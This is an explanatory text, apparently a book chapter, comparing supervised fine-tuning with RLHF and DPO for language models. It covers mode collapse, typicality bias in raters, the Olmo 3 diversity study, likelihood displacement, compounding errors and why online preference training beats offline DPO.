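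Different people, however, would write different demonstrations. If a third of them write A, a third B and a third C, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a third of the time. A model that gave A 80% of the time and the others 10% each would have an average loss of 1.61 instead of 1.10. SFT on varied demonstrations therefore penalises a model for dropping a wording that people use. Because SFT trains the model to match the demonstrators' probabilities, the model keeps the variety of their good answers but also copies their poor ones.

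Developers usually collect one demonstration per prompt, so most of this balancing has to happen across prompts. For example, one person might answer a question about tides in five words and another might answer a question about eclipses in fifty. The model uses the same parameters for both questions, so it can learn to give both short and long answers. This may work well enough with many prompts and many writers, which would help explain why SFT succeeds despite the argument against it. Goldberg's worry is more serious when the demonstrations are few or come from one source.

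With rankings, raters who find the three replies equally good will pick each about half the time in paired comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score. In the reweighting formula for RLHF, equal rewards multiply all three probabilities by the same factor, exp(reward/β), so each reply keeps its third. This is the tolerance Goldberg had in mind. But equal rewards don't add variety. If the SFT model gave A fifteen times as often as B, the preference-trained model will too, whatever the value of β.

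A rater who has to choose between two good answers must reject one of them, and DPO then lowers the probability of the rejected answer even if the rater chose at random. The effect of such arbitrary choices averages out only over many judgements, as it does with demonstrations, so the difference between the methods is smaller than the argument from diversity implies.

### How a slight preference removes the alternatives

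Exact ties are unusual. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B and C at 0.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose A over B 52.5% of the time, barely more than chance. Yet if β is 0.05, the best model under the KL penalty gives A about 79% of the time and B and C about 11% each.

| β | Probability of A (score 1.0) | Probability of B and of C (score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 32% each |
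| 0.1 | 58% | 21% each |
| 0.05 | 79% | 11% each |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | under 0.01% each |

When two answers start with equal probabilities, the ratio of their final probabilities is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The raters' odds of choosing A over B are 1.105 to 1. With a β of 1, the final ratio is also 1.105 to 1. With a β of 0.05, the odds are raised to the twentieth power, and the ratio becomes 7.4 to 1.

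Researchers call the result mode collapse, meaning that a model concentrates on one or a few of the good answers it could give. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the training objective itself causes this, and would do so even with unlimited computing and perfect optimisation. In their example, two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common. The better-scored answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

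The more usual explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which is large when demonstrators often give answers that the model rarely gives. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which is averaged over only the model's own answers. According to Lambert, a model trained with forward KL should cover every group of likely answers, while one trained with reverse KL can settle on a single group.

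GX-Chen and colleagues accept this intuition for simple models. A single bell curve cannot fit a target with two peaks, so it must either spread across both or fit only one. A language model is flexible enough to fit both, so the important question is whether the target has two peaks. In RLHF the target is the ideal reweighted model, so its shape depends on the rewards, the starting model and β.

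In one of their examples, the starting model gives an answer with a reward of 0.75 nearly seven times as often as an answer with a reward of 1.0. At a β of about 0.13, the difference in reward offsets this gap, and the trained model gives both answers equally often. A larger β makes the lower-reward answer more common, and a smaller β makes the higher-reward answer more common. Some values of β can therefore preserve several good answers, but a value that balances one pair of answers may not balance another.

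GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the scores. The developer has to decide what score makes an answer good enough, and the program then adjusts the rewards so that all answers above that threshold become equally likely. In the tides example, a threshold of 0.85 would return each of the three replies to a probability of one third. The researchers report that the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. The drawback is that differences above the threshold no longer count.

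Variety can also shrink during training when the good answers have identical scores. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each answer's effect on the expected reward depends on how often the model gives it. Suppose the model gives A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and a wrong answer 10%, and that right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Each right answer scores 0.1 above the average of 0.9. But the push on A is proportional to 0.4 × 0.1 and the push on B to 0.3 × 0.1, so A's lead over B grows although A is no better.

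Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. But the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use implies that when answers score exactly the same, any KL penalty restores the old ratio between them at the optimum. The pull towards A also weakens as wrong replies disappear, because right replies then score barely above the average. The problem is therefore most relevant to training without a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of being common by dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch.

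Experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) lend some support to the older explanation. On tasks where a program checks the answers, training with a reverse-KL penalty led to one style of solution, while training with a forward-KL penalty led to several. This suggests that the direction can matter in practice. But GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that a forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee diversity, because its target in reinforcement learning can also be concentrated on one answer.

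### Why raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of these small differences in reward to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge a text truer and better if it is easy to read. If raters judge answers this way, even a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would favour the conventional answer.

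Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r = r_true + α log π_base,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_base is the probability that a base model gives to the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. A base model is a reasonable measure of familiarity because it has learned which text is common.

The test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers, where the answers in each pair respond to the same prompt and are rated equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

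However, equally correct answers are not always equally good. A conventional answer may be clearer or better organised, and readers are then right to call it more helpful. Part of the measured preference for conventional answers may be a response to real quality, as with length in the summaries from OpenAI's early experiments.

When several answers are equally useful, typicality breaks the tie. With the biased reward, the formula for the best model raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If a model starts with 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the power is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 cannot be used directly in this calculation, because they relate probability per token to helpfulness ratings, which may be on a different scale from a reward model's scores.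 Typicality bias and the exponential are compatible explanations, because the raters' taste creates a small difference in reward and the optimisation enlarges its effect.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt as the remedy. In one example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about coffee getting mugged. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different jokes. In creative writing tests, prompts of this kind gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity.

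The probabilities may not be the important part of verbalized sampling. An appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking a model for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request achieved 93% coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt 78%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%. Either way, a model that tells the same joke five times when given a plain prompt can evidently still tell others.

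### What happens to summaries after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) is an early systematic comparison of SFT and RLHF. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using demonstrations and comparisons that OpenAI's summarisation team had collected. They trained one version with SFT only and another with SFT followed by RLHF, with a β of 0.05.

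For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled sixteen summaries from each version and measured how much the summaries differed in word sequences and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. To measure differences in meaning, the researchers used a separate model to turn each summary into a list of numbers, then calculated how far apart the lists were. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The models did not differ meaningfully in how often their summaries contradicted one another.

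Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF, as if the model used one style for everything. The reward model's scoring does not fully explain this, so something about the reinforcement learning itself must have added to the similarity. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of sixteen samples from the SFT model, the chosen summaries of different posts were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so.

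The RLHF model was also better. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred its summaries to the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. In a second set of tests, on general instructions, the advantage was clearest for the least familiar prompts, which combined several dependent steps in one request. When prompts differed less from the training data, the quality of the RLHF model's answers fell about as much as the SFT model's, or slightly more.

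These results apply mainly to short summaries. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures did not suit long answers, particularly because RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Those tests therefore provide little evidence either way about chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty lowered quality, as they expected, but also lowered diversity. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more diversity because it keeps the model closer to its SFT starting point. But the formula describes the best possible model, which PPO only approximates, so training may have produced a quite different model.

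### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Kirk and colleagues compared two points in one training procedure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested thirteen 7-billion-parameter models on fifteen tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions of value, and sampled sixteen answers to each prompt.

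The models belong to three lines trained from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the fifteen tasks.

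| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss of diversity happened during SFT, before the model was trained on any rankings. The 2.3 million SFT demonstrations came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow source. That fits the mathematics, because SFT reproduces the spread of its demonstrations, and demonstrations from two similar models have little spread. This left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct demonstrations came from a broader mix, and DPO removed more diversity from the resulting model. Both lines ended up with about a third of the original diversity.

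The models lost variety mostly in what they wrote about, not in their choice of words. On story prompts, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the measure for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Goldberg's argument concerns different wordings of one message, and that kind of variety did not disappear. We can't tell from these figures whether rankings helped to preserve it.

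Some of the lost variety was just variety in mistakes. The base model solved only 56% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and wrong answers can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program could check them. The drop that remained was a real narrowing, and the rest came from removing errors.

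| Task | Share of the lost diversity that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

For programming, the answer depends on the measure. The figures in the table come from a model that compares texts, which may rate two programs as similar even if they work differently. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' structure and found the Think model's correct solutions to HumanEval quite uniform, so the low figure for that test probably understates the narrowing.

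RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity but gained much less in quality. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not cause mode collapse, but it may have kept much of its diversity because the training changed so little.

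The study covers only one model family at one size, and its design does not separate the effect of the data from that of the method. The Instruct line started SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the −38 in the table is the net result of two rounds, the second of which recovered about 40% of what the first had lost. The study also did not test RLHF with human raters. Its reinforcement learning used checkable rewards without a KL penalty, and another model supplied some of the judgements for DPO.

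### SFT can correct too little variety, or too much

The recovery in the Instruct line suggests that SFT can increase variety if the demonstrations are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives the three replies about the tides equally often, that chance is 1 in 3. If it gives them 79%, 11% and 11% of the time, the chance rises to about 64%, the same as if it had only 1.6 equally likely replies. The collision ratio is the model's chance of a match divided by the chance for human answers. Here it would be about 1.9 if people used all three wordings equally. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

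Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision figures cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT reduces this divergence as it approaches its optimum, so a model that fits the human answers closely must also have about the right amount of variety. With limited data, the model can have too much variety or too little.

They then fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four came close to 1 on every survey. On human solutions to programming problems, measured by structural similarity, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

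This is good evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency towards uniform answers, and that a model can regain variety after its training as a chatbot. But the survey data is unusually well suited to this, because thousands of people answered the same questions. A typical chatbot dataset has one answer to each prompt, and if that answer comes from another chatbot, SFT trains the model to match that chatbot's variety rather than people's.

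Dierking and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which the training data always takes one side. They used questions about everyday decisions that reasonable people disagree about, for example because some value individual freedom more and others the good of the group. For each of six such contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied SFT to three models, DPO to one of them and RLHF to another.

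All three methods made the favoured side dominant when the prompt did not mention a point of view. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. The effect spread to topics absent from the training data and to free-form answers, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. Neither demonstrations nor rankings preserve the alternatives when the data is this one-sided.

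As training went on, the models also became less likely to follow instructions to argue from the other point of view, which they could do at the start. A weaker KL penalty made this decline steeper. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Brief SFT on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability, with little change to the default answers. So although verbalized sampling can recover hidden alternatives from an ordinary chatbot, sufficiently one-sided training can make them inaccessible to prompting.

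Dierking and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case and do not present it as a description of commercial chatbots, whose training combines many aims. Even so, if a small majority of people hold one view, a reward model trained on their preferences can turn that majority into a near-certainty, by the same arithmetic that favoured wording A.

### When less variety is what users want

People usually read only one answer to a question they ask a chatbot, so they benefit if training has removed the worse answers it might have given. In the Olmo 3 study, a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become formulaic. For a sum, a dosage or a line of code, most people would rather get the right answer every time than a range of different answers.

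Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend RLHF for chatbots, because users ask many things the training data did not cover. They suggest that SFT may be better for writing stories, for generating varied attacks to test another model's safety, and for methods that sample many answers and keep the best.

Variety is valuable in the last case because repeated attempts help only if they differ. A common technique is to sample sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem and take the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were so similar. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate because most of the sampled answers repeated the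 misconception.

A loss of variety can also affect a whole population without any one user noticing, since a person who gets a pleasant, predictable story may not know that a million others are getting the same one. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues think narrowing is most likely to do harm in creative writing and questions of value, because it may impose a single perspective where people legitimately disagree.

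A chatbot can avoid this without producing every perspective at random. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, a model asked for a recipe may reasonably suggest a dish with meat or dairy by default, as long as it changes the suggestion when it learns that the user is vegan.

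## Learning from its own answers, good and bad

A small language model may tell a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Supervised fine-tuning never addresses that mistake directly, because the model trains on a demonstration that gives Canberra whether or not it would have said Sydney. In preference training, a rater usually reads what the model wrote and can reject it. Supporters of preference training conclude from this that a model needs to see bad answers as well as good ones and, separately, that it learns more from text it wrote itself.

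### A teacher who never says no

Goldberg bases the claim about bad answers on learning theory. A teacher who gives only demonstrations controls everything the learner sees. If the teacher is careless or hostile, they can lead the learner to a wrong conclusion by leaving out important examples. A learner who can propose an answer and ask whether it is right can test that conclusion, and the teacher has to reveal that it is wrong.

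Goldberg's argument resembles well-known results, though he names no theorem. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could identify a language from an endless list of its sentences. For example, suppose a teacher has in mind either all the whole numbers or some finite set of them, and lists the members one by one. If the learner guesses "all of them" and the set is finite, no later example will contradict the guess. If the learner always guesses just the numbers listed so far, it will be wrong forever when the teacher means all of them. Gold proved that no strategy succeeds in every such case. But if the teacher also lists the numbers outside the set, the learner can guess "all of them" until an excluded number appears, and from then on guess exactly the members it has seen, which will eventually be the whole set.

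Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently find the rule behind a regular language by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A regular language is a kind of pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The learner can ask whether a particular string fits the pattern, and it can ask whether its current rule is right. If the rule is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

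A chatbot gets less help than Angluin's learner, because raters can judge a particular answer but nobody can inspect everything the chatbot might say and point to a counterexample.

The argument also assumes that the teacher replies truthfully, which Goldberg acknowledges and considers reasonable in a theoretical framework. The assumption is less safe in practice because raters often disagree, and during reinforcement learning a reward model scores answers in their place. A learner that can ask an unreliable teacher unlimited questions may learn the teacher's errors thoroughly.

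These theorems also describe the worst case. The contractors who write demonstrations for a laboratory may be careless, but they are not choosing examples to mislead the model. Goldberg thinks the argument partly explains the need for reinforcement learning, but he puts more weight on another argument, about invented facts, because this one depends on demonstrators being negligent, which they may not be.

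### What a rejection tells the model

Demonstrations carry some negative information. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia with Sydney 60% of the time, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%, and training can adjust a separate score for each city. The table shows the effect of a single update, equal in size, for each of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
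|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A demonstration says Canberra | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| A rater rejects Sydney | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| A rater prefers Canberra to Sydney | 19% | 72% | 9% |

The demonstration nearly halves the probability of Sydney even though nobody rejected it. The rejection alone moves some of Sydney's probability to Melbourne, which is also wrong. When a question has a single right answer, a demonstration gives the model most of what it needs. Rejections are more useful when many answers are acceptable. If a model opens every letter with a long apology, a demonstration without one doesn't show whether the apology is a fault or an acceptable way to begin.

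Chaudhari and colleagues draw the same contrast by comparing the update formulas. SFT updates the model using only good answers, whereas basic reinforcement learning uses every answer the model samples, weighted by its reward. They argue that this makes each update more informative, so the model learns from fewer samples and generalises better. They infer this from the formulas, not from experiments, and they concede that supervised training could also use undesirable answers.

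A model learns little from its own bad answers unless somebody judges them. A 2024 method called SPIN always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, with a simplified form of the loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of SFT. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Since automatic rejections add nothing on average in this case, any benefit from negative feedback must come from rejecting some of the model's answers and not others.

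### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO is supposed to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, but its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so the loss is lower. But the model now gives the preferred answer half as often, and 19 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that no rater compared.

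This is called likelihood displacement, and several research groups have observed it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that a model's probabilities for both chosen and rejected answers are much lower after DPO than before, including on test data the model had not seen in training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can make the preferred answer less likely when it is similar to the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single yes-or-no prompt with one-token answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

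A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents how negative each word is with one number: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Their starting probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%. Because "No" is less negative than "Never", training can raise "No" relative to "Never" by making the model's internal state less negative, but that also favours "Yes". One such update might leave "No" at 51%, "Never" at 2% and "Yes" at 47%. With a β of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64, so by that measure training is going well. This could not happen in the Australian example, where each city had its own score, but in a real model words and answers share parameters.

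Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". They suspect that displacement is often harmless, since DPO has improved many chatbots.

In one experiment, researchers used DPO solely to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models refused less often afterward. For each request, the researchers sampled two answers from the model and ranked refusals above answers that complied. If both answers were refusals, a separate reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, because the models had already had some safety training. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

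Razin and colleagues devised a score for how similarly a model represents two answers internally. In tests on two large preference datasets, training on pairs with high scores caused severe displacement, while training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answer more likely. Simple measures of similar wording did not predict the effect. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. DPO also worked properly on a different set of pairs, generated by various models and labeled by people.

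These results complicate the case for training on a model's own answers. Two samples from one model are likely to be similar, and similar pairs are the ones DPO handles badly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a fall in an answer's probability is sometimes correct. Roughly, a DPO update raises an answer's probability if it wins comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply, and lowers it if it wins less often. If raters prefer an answer 60% of the time but the model's probabilities imply 80%, the answer's probability should fall.

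### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Before the rise of chatbots, the main argument for letting a learner practise was that errors compound. Suppose a car learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver. Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of drifting. If the car drifts slightly, it is in a situation its training barely covered, so it is likely to steer badly and drift further.

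SFT has the same structure. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. If it gets a name wrong in the first line, it must continue a paragraph that no demonstrator would have begun that way.

Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each token, and that everything it writes after a mistake is bad. A 100-token answer will then contain about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token answer about 19, nearly four times as many. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

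In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed to reduce compounding errors by letting the learner act, asking an expert what to do in each resulting situation, and training on the expert's replies. These replies are demonstrations, so for a chatbot the method would mean asking people to continue or correct the model's half-finished answers. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to train on the model's own text, but they give no particular reason to rank it.

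Bagnell also co-wrote *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in which Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models as it stands. They point out that a driver can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model cannot delete a token it has written. Practice in recovering from mistakes seems to help only if the model can backtrack, and some researchers have experimented with models that can. A chatbot can still write that its last sentence was wrong, and a model that reasons at length before answering has more room to do this. In a two-line answer to a factual question, however, one mistake may already have spoiled the whole answer.

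### Fresh answers and rejected answers

RLHF trains a model on answers it has just generated and penalizes the bad ones. To learn which of these features explains RLHF's success, researchers need methods that have only one of them.

Rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own best answers, trains on newly generated text but doesn't penalize bad answers. Suppose the model writes a good answer 30% of the time. If developers sample four answers to each prompt and a reliable judge picks the best, they will have at least one good answer for 76% of prompts. A model that learned to match the selected answers would then write a good answer 76% of the time, and more than 99% of the time after a second round. Imitation can therefore produce large gains without penalizing any answer, as long as someone has ranked the answers first. When all four samples are bad, however, the method trains the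 model to copy the least bad of them.

Offline DPO penalises rejected answers, but those answers come from a fixed collection that may look less and less like the model's own writing as training proceeds.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared fine-tuning methods on small artificial problems and on full-size language models. In general, methods that sampled from the current model or pushed down the probability of some answers did better than offline methods that only imitated good answers. Tajwar and colleagues note that both techniques make training mode-seeking, meaning that it can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of good answers instead of covering everything in the data. This concentration is also why answers often become less varied after preference training.

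Researchers at Google DeepMind then investigated why fresh answers help. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses "online" to mean training on new samples. The online methods performed clearly better, and neither the range nor the quality of the answers in the offline dataset convincingly explained the gap by itself. The offline models were better than the online models at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers.

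The answers need not come from the latest version of the model, either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with checkable results and on general instructions without them. They also tried semi-online training, which only occasionally updates the copy of the model that writes the answers. The online and semi-online versions of both algorithms performed about equally well, and all did much better than offline training. The source of the answers evidently mattered more than whether the algorithm counted as reinforcement learning.

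### Why the reward model should be a waste of time

The success of online training is puzzling. RLHF begins with a fixed set of human choices, which developers use to train a reward model that then ranks the chatbot's new answers. Swamy and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that compressing the human choices into a reward model can lose information about them but never add any. The new answers add no human choices either, since their labels come from the reward model. Training the chatbot directly on the original choices, as DPO does, would seem better.

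They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes produce the same result. The main condition is that the reward model and the chatbot are equally expressive, meaning that every scoring rule the reward model can represent corresponds to a set of answer probabilities the chatbot can represent, and vice versa. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and, when there is a reference model, that the chatbot can represent the best policy. The result holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

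For example, suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. Raters choose A 75% of the time, the SFT model gives both equally often, and β is 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when A scores 1.10 more than B. The ideal chatbot for that reward model then gives A three times as often as B, because e^1.10 is about 3. DPO directly fits the ratio of probabilities that best predicts the choices, without computing scores first, and that ratio is also 3 to 1.

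The condition is plausible, because developers often build the reward model and the chatbot from the same network and start both from the same SFT model. If the theorem held in practice, sampling new answers would be a waste of time.

### The same comparisons, used twice

To find where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues returned to the task of summarising Reddit posts. They used openly available Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained the models by SFT on about 117,000 human summaries, then trained one version by offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding only a final layer that outputs a score.

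For the online version, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair for DPO. The researchers generated all the summaries in one batch instead of sampling continuously. They kept the algorithm and its settings the same, so the two versions differed only in their training pairs. They also tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored higher than earlier studies had reported.

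GPT-4o judged the models on 600 posts and clearly preferred the online ones. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller fractions of the human data, the online model's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

They also ran the online procedure on a model already trained with offline DPO. The model improved further, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as DPO. A second pass of offline DPO over those comparisons produced a worse model than the online procedure did. The online procedure also improved a mathematical measure of how well the model fitted the human data while staying near its starting point, so the gain did not come only from matching GPT-4o's preferences.

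This experiment compares two ways of using preference rankings, so it cannot show whether rankings are better than demonstrations. Every version starts from the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations.

### Explanations that do not fit

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations before offering their own.

- Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves. The DeepMind researchers arrived at this view after ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that it names no mechanism, because the labels on the fresh samples come from a reward model that saw only the old data.
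- Online training may keep the model closer to its reference model, as the KL penalty is meant to do. This probably contributes, but adding an explicit penalty to offline DPO does not close the whole gap in other studies, and in these experiments both versions used the same form of regularisation.
- The extra samples may make the optimisation easier, as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the original ones determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added posts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training. The win rate barely changed.
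- Reward models may make better use of varied data. The researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round after offline DPO still helped.
- Reward models may cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which left the original difference unexplained.

In the last of these tests, Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which gives a whole answer one score, with models that compute a score for each token from their own probabilities and add these scores up. DPO trains the second kind. The ordinary reward models predicted human choices most accurately, followed by the token-by-token models without a reference model, then the DPO models. The models ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many new summaries.

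### Simple judges and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for writing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires knowing that it should reach the exit without going through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every square. Examples that teach the learner which way to turn are much harder to collect.

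DPO has to learn something like the complicated rule for writing directly, because its score for a token must reflect how good the finished answer is likely to be, given everything that could follow. An ordinary reward model only has to judge the finished answer. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, as a good deal of research suggests, the reward model will learn more from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then turns the simple rule for judging into a complicated rule for writing, which requires computing but no further human choices.

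The theorem is still true, because both routes could reach the same answer with ideal training and unlimited data. With limited data, training a reward model first restricts the search to chatbots that are optimal for some simple scoring rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all chatbots, including many that fit the comparisons by chance.

Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries was nearly as good at picking the best summary as a reward model of the same size, and a much larger reward model was no better.

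If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when writing an answer is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for summaries of only two words, which leave little to plan, and the online round added about one percentage point at most. They then replaced human taste with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would need to know the human summary of each post to apply this measure, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online round gave no improvement in this test, though a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

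Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave so little room for improvement that no method could show a large gain. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model learned from pairs of summaries by the SFT model, and these pairs did not include the human summary used to decide which was better. The reward model may therefore have been inaccurate, so the result would also fit a simpler explanation, that online training is only as good as its reward model. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. They tested it on one kind of task, with models that are small by current standards.

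### A judge that cannot write

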